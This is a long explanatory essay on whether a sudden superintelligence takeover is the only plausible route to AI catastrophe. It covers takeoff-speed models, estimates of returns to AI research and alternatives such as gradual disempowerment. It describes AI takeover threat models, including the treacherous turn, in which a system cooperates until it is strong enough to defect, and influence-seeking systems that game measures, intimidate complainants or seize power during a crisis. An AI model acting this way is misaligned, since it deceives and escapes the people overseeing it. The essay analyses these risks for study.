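# Is a sudden, uncontrollable superintelligence the only plausible path to AI catastrophe?

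## The sudden-takeover scenario and the claim that it is the only path

An AI catastrophe is very large harm that results from the development or use of artificial intelligence. Philosophers and computer scientists have debated the possibility for decades, and one scenario has dominated the debate. In it, an AI system improves within days or months until it far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a level called superintelligence. Nobody can control the system, and it takes over the world in pursuit of goals its makers never intended. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes abrupt events of this sort as the usual subject of debate about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

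Other writers have described other routes to catastrophe. People might gradually lose their influence over the economy and the state as AI does more of the work. A small group might seize power with AI that obeys it, or someone might use AI to build a weapon. Many lesser harms might weaken society until it collapses under one more shock. A person could reject the claim that sudden takeover is the only plausible route (the exclusivity claim) and still believe that superintelligence is dangerous.

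### The standard story, step by step

The first step in the sudden-takeover argument comes from a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Good did not predict catastrophe in that paper. The passages from it collected on organism.earth include a claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and a forecast that one would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. The forecast was wrong, but later writers kept the argument about self-improvement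 and added the claim that it could end in catastrophe.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained that the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on how much further improvement each improvement leads to. He compared this to a pile of uranium. If each neutron produces on average less than one further neutron, the reaction dies out. If it produces slightly more than one, the reaction grows steadily, and if it produces well over one, the pile explodes. In the explosive case for AI, a system rewrites its own software, or buys or steals more computing power, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory. By the time those easy gains run out, it is capable enough to design its own molecular machinery. Yudkowsky also described slower cases, and growth models and measurements are evidence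 about which case is right. He noted that an explosion need not be bad, since the outcome depends on the AI's goals.

The faster AI improves, the more a lead over rival projects matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) relies on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which Katja Grace's reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), summarises as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. In the past, leading technology projects have been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A project six months behind the leader is still a serious rival if going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes ten years, but if it takes a week, the leader finishes before that project has begun.

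The same guide includes a dissent from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that new technologies usually spread and that a small group with an edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which Christiano thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a project spending $100 billion would need a hundredfold jump. One reader objected that an AI could steal instead of producing, or could concentrate on a well-chosen target such as the world's armies. Christiano answered that the world would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm would be to confiscate the world's, unless the jump in capability was rapid and took everyone by surprise. Both sides seem to accept that a small project's chance of gaining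 a decisive advantage depends heavily on how sudden the jump is.

The next step in the scenario, the conflict with human survival, rests on two theses that Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*, before the book appeared. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so a highly intelligent agent could care only about counting grains of sand. Bostrom allowed some exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible and doesn't give a probability that any actual AI will have bad goals, although Bostrom thought a simple goal like sand-counting would be easier to build in than anything resembling human values.

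The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any final goal. A machine whose only goal is to compute more digits of pi would bear nobody any ill will, but more computers would let it compute more digits, people might switch it off, and people are themselves made of useful matter. If it expects to compute more digits with humanity gone, it has a reason to get rid of humanity. Modest goals may not help much. A machine built to make 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources indefinitely to keep checking that it really had made 32.

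Bostrom acknowledged that the drive for unlimited resources is clearest in an agent with no serious rivals. Among agents of similar power, he said, strategic considerations complicate matters in ways people do not fully understand. An agent with no easy way of getting more resources may also not find it worth the effort. So the step from strange goals to human extinction depends on the decisive advantage, which in turn depends on speed.

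*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) uses the idea of a "treacherous turn" to explain why people might not notice and fix the problem in time. A weak AI has reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, because cooperating helps it survive and gain trust, but once it is strong enough it can stop. In Bostrom's example, self-driving vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as their software gets smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment, like the results, and release it. As Bostrom puts it, "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". The turn doesn't require deliberate deceit. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy might do so in ordinary ways for years, until it becomes capable enough to discover that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it has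 a decisive strategic advantage by then, any attempt to stop it fails. One difficulty with the argument is that a safe system and a dangerous one that is still cooperating would both produce good test results, so testing behaviour alone could never quite settle whether a system is safe.

### Possible, likeliest or only

Discussions of this story often run together three different claims:

- Sudden takeover could happen.
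- Sudden takeover is the likeliest route to AI catastrophe.
- Sudden takeover is the only plausible route to AI catastrophe.

The arguments above mostly concern whether a sudden takeover could happen and how probable it is once an intelligence explosion begins. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the thesis of Bostrom's book as saying that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion, and that such an explosion is a serious possibility. This thesis implies nothing about what might go wrong if no explosion takes place.

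An exchange from 2016 shows how easily the claims are confused. Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan a four-step argument for worry, in which one step was that there is a possibility of AI gaining capability very rapidly. Caplan (2016) replied that, taken literally, there is a possibility of that in every scenario, and wished for a probability with a time frame. Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities matter but held that nobody has good knowledge of the dates. Another of Caplan's remarks bears on the exclusivity claim more than either of them seems to have intended. He found dangerous AI plausible, but only because governments would build it on purpose, which is a route to harm that doesn't involve an uncontrollable AI. This did not alarm him much, since dangerous governments already exist.

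One well-supported alternative is enough to refute the claim that sudden takeover is the only plausible path to AI catastrophe, even if that alternative is improbable. Suppose, for illustration, that sudden takeover accounts for 80% of the total risk of AI catastrophe and seizure of power by the people who control AI accounts for 10%. Sudden takeover would then be by far the most likely path, but the claim would still be false. To count as plausible, the alternative should have a mechanism and some reason to believe that each step of it could occur, rather than just being a story nobody can disprove.

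Evidence of very fast AI progress also doesn't show that sudden takeover is the only path to catastrophe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from the premise that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and it lists AI-enabled autocracies and new weapons of mass destruction among the resulting challenges.

### What the other routes leave out

In the standard story, a superintelligent AI takes over suddenly and people lose control of it. Each alternative could happen without at least one of these three elements.

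In a slow AI takeover, misaligned systems (those pursuing goals their developers or users did not intend) gain the upper hand over years rather than suddenly, perhaps after people have put them in charge of factories and law enforcement. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any coordinated seizure of power.

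In a human takeover, the AI stays under human control, and the people who control it use it to take lasting, illegitimate power. In a set of scenarios for advanced AI, the Centre for Future Generations warns of a related but milder outcome, in which power concentrates among model developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners.

Misuse, such as a terrorist group using AI to help make a biological weapon, does not require superintelligence, because the AI only has to be good enough at the task. Accumulative risk does not require it either. Kasirzadeh describes this risk as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

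These routes differ in what they require, but they can overlap in practice. A human takeover might be very sudden. A series of AI accidents might serve as a warning and make a later takeover less likely, or it might damage institutions so badly that they can no longer respond. This overlap makes it harder to assign probabilities, but it doesn't support the claim that sudden superintelligence is the only path, because a catastrophe that needed several causes was not caused by a sudden superintelligence alone.

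### How bad counts as a catastrophe

The answer also depends on how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe. One threshold in the literature on global risks is ten million deaths. Existential catastrophe is a much higher bar in one respect, since even a disaster that killed a billion people would not qualify if the survivors eventually recovered. A pandemic from an AI-designed pathogen could plausibly kill millions without having any plausible path to extinction. The claim that sudden takeover is the only path is therefore easier to refute if catastrophe means millions of deaths rather than extinction, because the claim must then rule out many more scenarios.

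A catastrophe can be existential without mass death. An unbreakable worldwide dictatorship might kill relatively few people and still qualify, because it would permanently close off most of what humanity could have become. The same goes for a world in which people live comfortably but no longer decide anything.

Definitions can also settle part of the question before any evidence is considered. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. Read strictly, this leaves little room for catastrophe by accumulation. A looser reading might allow it by treating the final triggering event as the decisive one, but then the definition no longer favours the sudden-takeover scenario.

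### Sorting the takeover stories

Even among AI takeover stories, sudden takeover is only one variant. Clarke and Martin (2021) compared seven prominent stories and found that three variables were enough to tell them apart. The first is speed, or whether capabilities jump far faster than past progress would suggest. The second is the number of systems that take over. The third is the kind of misalignment. Misalignment is "outer" if developers trained the system on an objective that fails to capture what people want, and "inner" if the system came out of training with a goal different from that objective.

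| Story | Speed | Systems | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box (the standard story) | Fast | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy | Fast | Many | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Production Web | Slow | Many | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Slow | Many | Inner |
| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | Slow | One | Outer or inner |

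Two rows separate features that seem to belong together in the standard story. In the flash economy, several systems become superintelligent within months and divide the world among themselves, so the change is fast but no single system wins. In the soft-takeoff story, one system wins after years in which many AI systems have worked across the economy. Human takeover, misuse and accumulative risk have no row, because the classification covers only takeovers by AI.

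The fast and slow stories also depend on different assumptions. In the brain-in-a-box case, the AI must be able to overpower the world starting from next to nothing, but people's failure to respond needs no explanation because they had no time. In most of the slow cases, AI already runs much of the economy when things go wrong, so it needs less extraordinary abilities to take control, and in part 1 of *What failure looks like* it never has to seize anything. But the slow stories need an explanation for why people would keep deploying such systems for years, in some versions through a series of visible disasters. The usual explanation is competition between companies and between states, which would have to be very strong in the stories with the most visible warnings.

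## Models and measurements of how fast AI could become superintelligent

The fast and slow takeover stories differ mainly on takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Yudkowsky uses a comparison with a pile of uranium to explain how a small difference in returns could determine whether AI progress fizzles or explodes, but the comparison includes no numbers for AI. Forecasters and economists have since turned the idea into a model with one central quantity, which they have begun to estimate from the record of AI research.

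### The feedback model

In the simplest model of AI software progress, A = R^r. A is the efficiency of the software, so when A doubles, the same computer chips can do twice as much AI work. R is the total research effort that has gone into the software so far. The exponent r measures the returns to research, so each time R doubles, A doubles r times. It already accounts for good ideas getting harder to find, because a low r means that later gains take far more effort than earlier ones.

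While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, monthly effort grows in proportion to A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Each doubling of A requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the previous doubling. But the AI researchers now supply twice as much effort per month, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the one before. Successive doublings therefore take less time if r is above 1 and more time if r is below 1, even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing in both cases.

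Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If the first takes six months, how long all ten take depends heavily on r.

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 7 years | 27 years |

An r above 1 means that progress accelerates, but not necessarily that it jumps within days or weeks. At r = 1.2, each doubling is faster than the last, yet the thousandfold gain still takes more than three years. At r = 2, the last five doublings take three months, but they follow nearly 17 months of accelerating progress. However large r is, each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before, so a thousandfold gain that starts with a six-month doubling takes at least about a year.

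A takeoff within weeks would need a very short first doubling. This could happen if a company automated its research all at once and gained the equivalent of many times its former staff. With a first doubling of one month, ten doublings would take a little over three months at r = 2 and about six months at r = 1.2. Although r gets most of the attention, how abruptly research is automated matters at least as much.

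### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses data on recent AI models and on staff numbers at leading AI companies. Efficiency doubled about 1.33 times a year and staff numbers doubled about 1.24 times a year, which gives an r of 1.07.

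Other researchers have used longer records or different fields. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) divided the pace of progress in several areas of software by the growth of research inputs. Davidson and Houlden (2025) relied on computer vision in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* Ho and Whitfill (2025) also relied on computer vision in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, and made an estimate for language models as well. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used computer chess in *Estimating Idea Production*.

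| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Recent AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

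Most of the central estimates are above 1, but all but one of the ranges extend to 1 or below. In the six-month example, a thousandfold gain takes about four years at Tadepalli's central value, 17 months at the top of the range, and nearly 1,800 years at the bottom.

Davidson and Houlden also estimated how large an explosion would be. They combined r with guesses about how much full automation would initially speed up research and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They thought it about 60% likely that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. Three years of progress in one would still fall short of the standard story, in which a single system leaves the rest of the world behind before anyone can react.

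A single number may also not be enough to describe research. In the simple model, enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a brilliant one, so a large enough number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the best scientist at OpenAI. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a chip yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, while improving only capability spreads the same chips over more tasks without adding any AI labour. An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

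To estimate the returns on capability, Tadepalli starts from the time horizon, a measure by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how task lengths vary in METR's test set, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of this progress that came from extra computing power, Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

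Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the result depends heavily on the input estimates. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of that growth rate differ by a factor of ten. The analysis also leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any human, which would make an explosion more likely and plays a large part in the AI 2027 forecast. It leaves out experiments too, which could make an explosion much less likely.

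### Could a shortage of chips stop it?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. In a software explosion the number of chips stays roughly fixed, because new chip factories take years to build. If doubling the AI workforce without adding chips for experiments multiplies research effort by only 2^s, where s is less than 1, then progress accelerates only if r × s is above 1. If s is one half, r has to exceed 2, and every central estimate in the table is below 2.

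The problem could also get worse as the AI workforce grows. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for scarce chips without limit, but if it is below 1, extra labour can raise output only up to a ceiling. For example, with an elasticity of one half and equal weights on labour and chips, even an infinite supply of AI researchers would only double research output.

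Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from data on research computing and wages, and got opposite answers from two reasonable models. In their baseline model, labour and chips replace each other easily, so an intelligence explosion could happen. Their alternative model accounts for experiments near the frontier getting larger as the best AI models get larger. It gives an elasticity of about zero, which means that extra AI researchers without extra chips would achieve almost nothing.

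In reply to this objection, Eth and Davidson argued that better researchers can do more with the chips they have by running smaller experiments, stopping failing ones early and choosing better ones. They added that as training becomes more efficient, an experiment of a given quality needs less computing power. In a separate essay, Davidson noted that the largest training runs have grown about as fast as companies' total computing power, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run has hardly risen, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is a fair answer to the claim that progress needs ever more near-frontier experiments. It is a weaker answer to the claim that progress needs some minimum number of them each month, because an AI workforce a thousand times larger would still have to wait for the same machines.

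A shortage of chips could also slow progress by reducing the benefit of better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help mainly in large training runs contributed a factor of about 2,700, and only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the consequence with an extreme case in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, a company gains nothing from improving its algorithms further until it gets more chips.

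Data could also be a constraint. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of each year's public methods and each year's public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Tests this small can't establish whether frontier models follow the same pattern, but if they do, AI researchers would need to produce better data as well as better code. They might be able to, since Cunningham and colleagues note that AI systems could help design the practice environments that companies now use in training.

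There may also be growth spurts that at first look like explosions but then stop. If two steps of training each account for half the cost, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half because the other step remains. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts of this sort because they expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others.

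### Smooth progress and slow effects

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that takeoff would happen without a sudden break. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates a doubling takes more than twenty years, so his slow takeoff would still be the fastest economic change in history.

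Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving AI, someone will build one that is merely decent at it. Many companies will want that weaker system, so it will already have changed the economy by the time the better one arrives. The usual counterexample is human evolution. Human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans built cities and rockets. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, so a large gain was available as soon as selection began to favour the relevant skills. AI companies select for useful skills all the time, so fewer large gains should remain.

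He would be wrong if nearly finished systems were almost worthless until they gained some key ability that made them enormously powerful. The steady commercial growth of language models supports his view so far. But his argument is about the progress that the world as a whole sees. If a company kept its best systems for its own research and sold only older ones, its internal progress could be smooth while everyone outside experienced a jump.

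In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad goes further and doubts that self-improving AI would quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders have not supplied it. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that any step that resists improvement will hold back the rest, and that physical limits on energy and computing will eventually slow improvement. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, such as in the ratings of chess programs.

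These objections vary in strength. Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find includes computer chips, where keeping up the usual rate of progress takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But chip density doubled about twenty times while the research workforce doubled about four times, which gives returns of around 5 in the feedback model, well above 1, so growing difficulty alone doesn't prevent an explosion. Physical limits matter only if progress reaches them before AI is dangerous, and nobody knows how far away they are. The chess example partly reflects the choice of units, since each fixed gain in rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor. Bottlenecks are a serious problem for the sudden-takeover scenario, because the estimates of r come from periods when companies were adding people and chips together.

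Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. A hospital with a much better diagnostic system still has to retrain its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and persuade its patients. They do call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

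Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. They also think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term in narrow skills, such as coding and mathematics, than in the broad range of skills that the economy depends on.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that an ordinary AI product will transform society overnight, but a weaker reason to doubt a sudden takeover. A hostile superintelligence could break into computers or deceive people without needing approval from institutions such as hospitals. Slow adoption would still leave it with fewer robots, automated factories and AI-run weapons to seize, so it would have to achieve more by itself. If AI is much better at tasks with easily checked results than at open-ended ones, it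 may be excellent at writing software long before it is good at the strategy and persuasion that a takeover would require.

### What AI companies measured in 2026

By 2026 AI companies were publishing figures on their own research, so the models could be compared with current practice. Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They roughly estimated that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI had made them about four times as productive after a 16-point rise in the index. That is 9% per point, compounded. At the 15% threshold, the same rise would have made them more than nine times as productive.

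The fourfold figure is the engineers' own estimate. Cunningham and colleagues think it is too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold, but they also think the gain per point is increasing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. An average over the previous year and a half could easily fail to reflect such a recent change.

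*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. These are success rates on tasks that people chose to delegate, so they don't measure how much faster research as a whole is going. If the hardest tenth of a project still takes people as long as before, automating everything else can make the project at most ten times as fast.

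OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows a sharper change. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

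The fast decline might be the early part of an explosion, but it could also have a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. A company that fixes such a problem can apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power it couldn't exploit before. If that is what happened, the decline is a catch-up and should slow down again, whereas a decline driven by AI should continue or steepen. The record since February is too short to tell which explanation is right, and it covers only one company's models on one kind of text.

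Loss also doesn't reflect much of what makes recent models capable. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. By that measure, ability could increase greatly with no change in pretraining loss.

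Progress on broader measures has sped up too, though less. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. It looked for the same change in four metrics and found it in all but one, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Companies have not trained their models much for those conditions.

In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist broke the index down by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, with fairly steady progress before and after each change. Perhaps reasoning training gave both companies the same one-time boost, and Anthropic got it later. Many people had attributed Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with its research, but agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's. A feedback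 loop should keep raising the rate of progress, so a single increase followed by steady progress looks more like the effect of a new technique.

Google DeepMind's evidence points towards steady progress. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that the laboratory had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet in an interview that The News International covered in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements could be true if new ideas are getting harder to find, because a laboratory might then need more and more help from AI just to keep the same pace. Things may also have changed between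 the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training. This makes a software-driven intelligence explosion somewhat more believable. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic discovered those algorithms while its supply of chips was growing.

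None of the 2026 data show what happens when AI does nearly all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, because no company has been in that position. Steady progress today doesn't rule out a jump later, because the last human steps could be slowing research a great deal. If AI did half the steps instantly, research would go twice as fast; at 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times, so most of the acceleration would come at the end. Fast progress today isn't proof that a jump is coming either, since new techniques and extra chips can produce fast progress without any feedback loop. A better test would be to hold a research team's people and chips constant, give it successively better AI, and see whether its rate of progress kept rising.

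### Would a fast takeoff rule out the other routes?

If the high estimates of r are right, chips are no obstacle and takeoff lasts a few months, then slower routes to catastrophe would have less time to develop. Gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk both need years, and a superintelligence that seized control in the first month would stop them before they caused a catastrophe.

But speed doesn't determine the AI's goals or whom it obeys. If it obeyed its developers, they would have something close to the decisive strategic advantage that Bostrom described, and they could use it to seize power. Cunningham and colleagues warn that under a rapid acceleration even a small technical lead could become a very large gap in power between companies or states, and that political elites could use a temporary advantage to capture institutions. A seizure of power by humans may well be more likely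 in a fast takeoff than a slow one, because rivals, courts and voters would have less time to respond.

Other catastrophes could happen before or after the takeoff. A terrorist group could cause mass deaths with AI well short of superintelligence, during the first doublings. If people still controlled obedient superintelligent systems after the takeoff, they could hand over one decision after another for decades until they had no real influence left. Estimates of r only help predict how fast takeoff would be. For sudden takeover to be the only path to catastrophe, takeoff would have to be fast, the resulting AI would have to be hostile and uncontrollable, and nothing else could go badly wrong in the meantime.

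## Arguments that people could lose control gradually

A gradual loss of control would give people years to react, and writers have offered several reasons why they might lose control anyway.

### Measurable goals and systems that seek influence

Christiano thought that an AI catastrophe would probably not look like a powerful, malicious system taking its makers by surprise. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he offered two explanations of how it might happen instead.

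One explanation is that AI will be much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals that are not. Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote is harder, because there is no quick way to test whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it helps with the first task more than the second. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints might begin by policing better. If the AI keeps looking for ways to lower the number, it will eventually find that hiding failures and intimidating complainants also reduce complaints.

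For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Christiano expected this to become too complicated for people, who would then hand the work to AI systems that also pursue some measurable target. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Many people would be getting richer, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something was.

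The early steps are easy to believe because institutions already chase bad targets. The later steps depend on AI getting better at gaming measures faster than it improves the measures. That isn't obvious, since AI could also read every police file and interview every complainant, which would make good policing easier to measure.

Christiano's other explanation is that some AI systems will seek influence. Training tests a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would score well, because scoring well gets it deployed. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it very plausible that it would do so by default. He was partly reassured that training changes a system in small steps, so the system might learn to do roughly what people want before it is clever enough to gain anything by seeking influence.

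Influence-seeking systems would make themselves useful at first. A few would fail visibly, as when an automated company takes money and disappears. If people handled these failures well, they might never see a medium-sized disaster that would prompt a stronger response. Society would come to depend on so many automated systems that it could not recover if they all failed at once. During a war or a cyberattack, a few systems might misbehave, which would worsen the crisis and push other systems into conditions they had never met in training. The influence-seeking systems would then have more to gain from seizing power than from cooperating. Accumulative risk also ends in a collapse after a shock, but in this scenario the survivors would face capable machines with goals of their own. In a less violent version, an automated army would one day ignore an order from its generals.

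The build-up takes years, but the final loss of control may take days. This last stage resembles the sudden-takeover scenario, except that it involves many systems, and people have already put them in charge of important things.

### Companies that nobody can stop

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) tells a story in which no single system, company or government causes the catastrophe. Several software companies sell AI tools that manage staff. Managers find that the tools can do almost all of their work, and businesses that don't use them fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction, utilities and robotics, until together they can produce everything they need. Critch calls this network the production web.

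People get cheap goods and generous retirement packages. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and they would struggle to win in court, because courts judge competition cases mainly by whether consumers are benefiting. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

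Critch retold the story with some details changed, but the ending is always the same. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more business and the stricter ones relent. Critch compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. If a government shut down one reckless company, its competitors would take over its customers. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as make individual AI systems safe.

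However, competition alone doesn't explain why everyone would lose. An AI-run company that faithfully served its shareholders could join the production web, work just as efficiently and still spend its profits as they wished, and they presumably want to survive. Catastrophe would require faithful AI to be much slower or more expensive than unfaithful AI, or the damage to be like pollution, which no single owner can prevent. Critch's companies do have unfaithful AI, because training gave them opaque objectives that only loosely match what anyone intended. Governments have limited pollution before, often slowly, but they did not have to regulate companies that ran nearly the whole economy.

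### Why institutions have served people

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose control even if no AI seeks power or deceives anyone. In its account, economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately influence them through elections and consumer choice. People also have protection that nobody designed, because institutions have needed them to work, pay taxes and take part. A government that starves its workers loses revenue, and a company that drives away its staff stops producing. If AI can do the work, this protection disappears. Votes and consumer choice then lose force too, because fewer people have money or important jobs to back them up.

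This argument assumes that institutions currently serve people reasonably well. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours concedes in its profile *Gradual disempowerment* that institutions have also produced wars and pollution, but notes that people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. The assumption can be fairly weak, because the argument only requires that institutions serve people better now than they would if they didn't need people.

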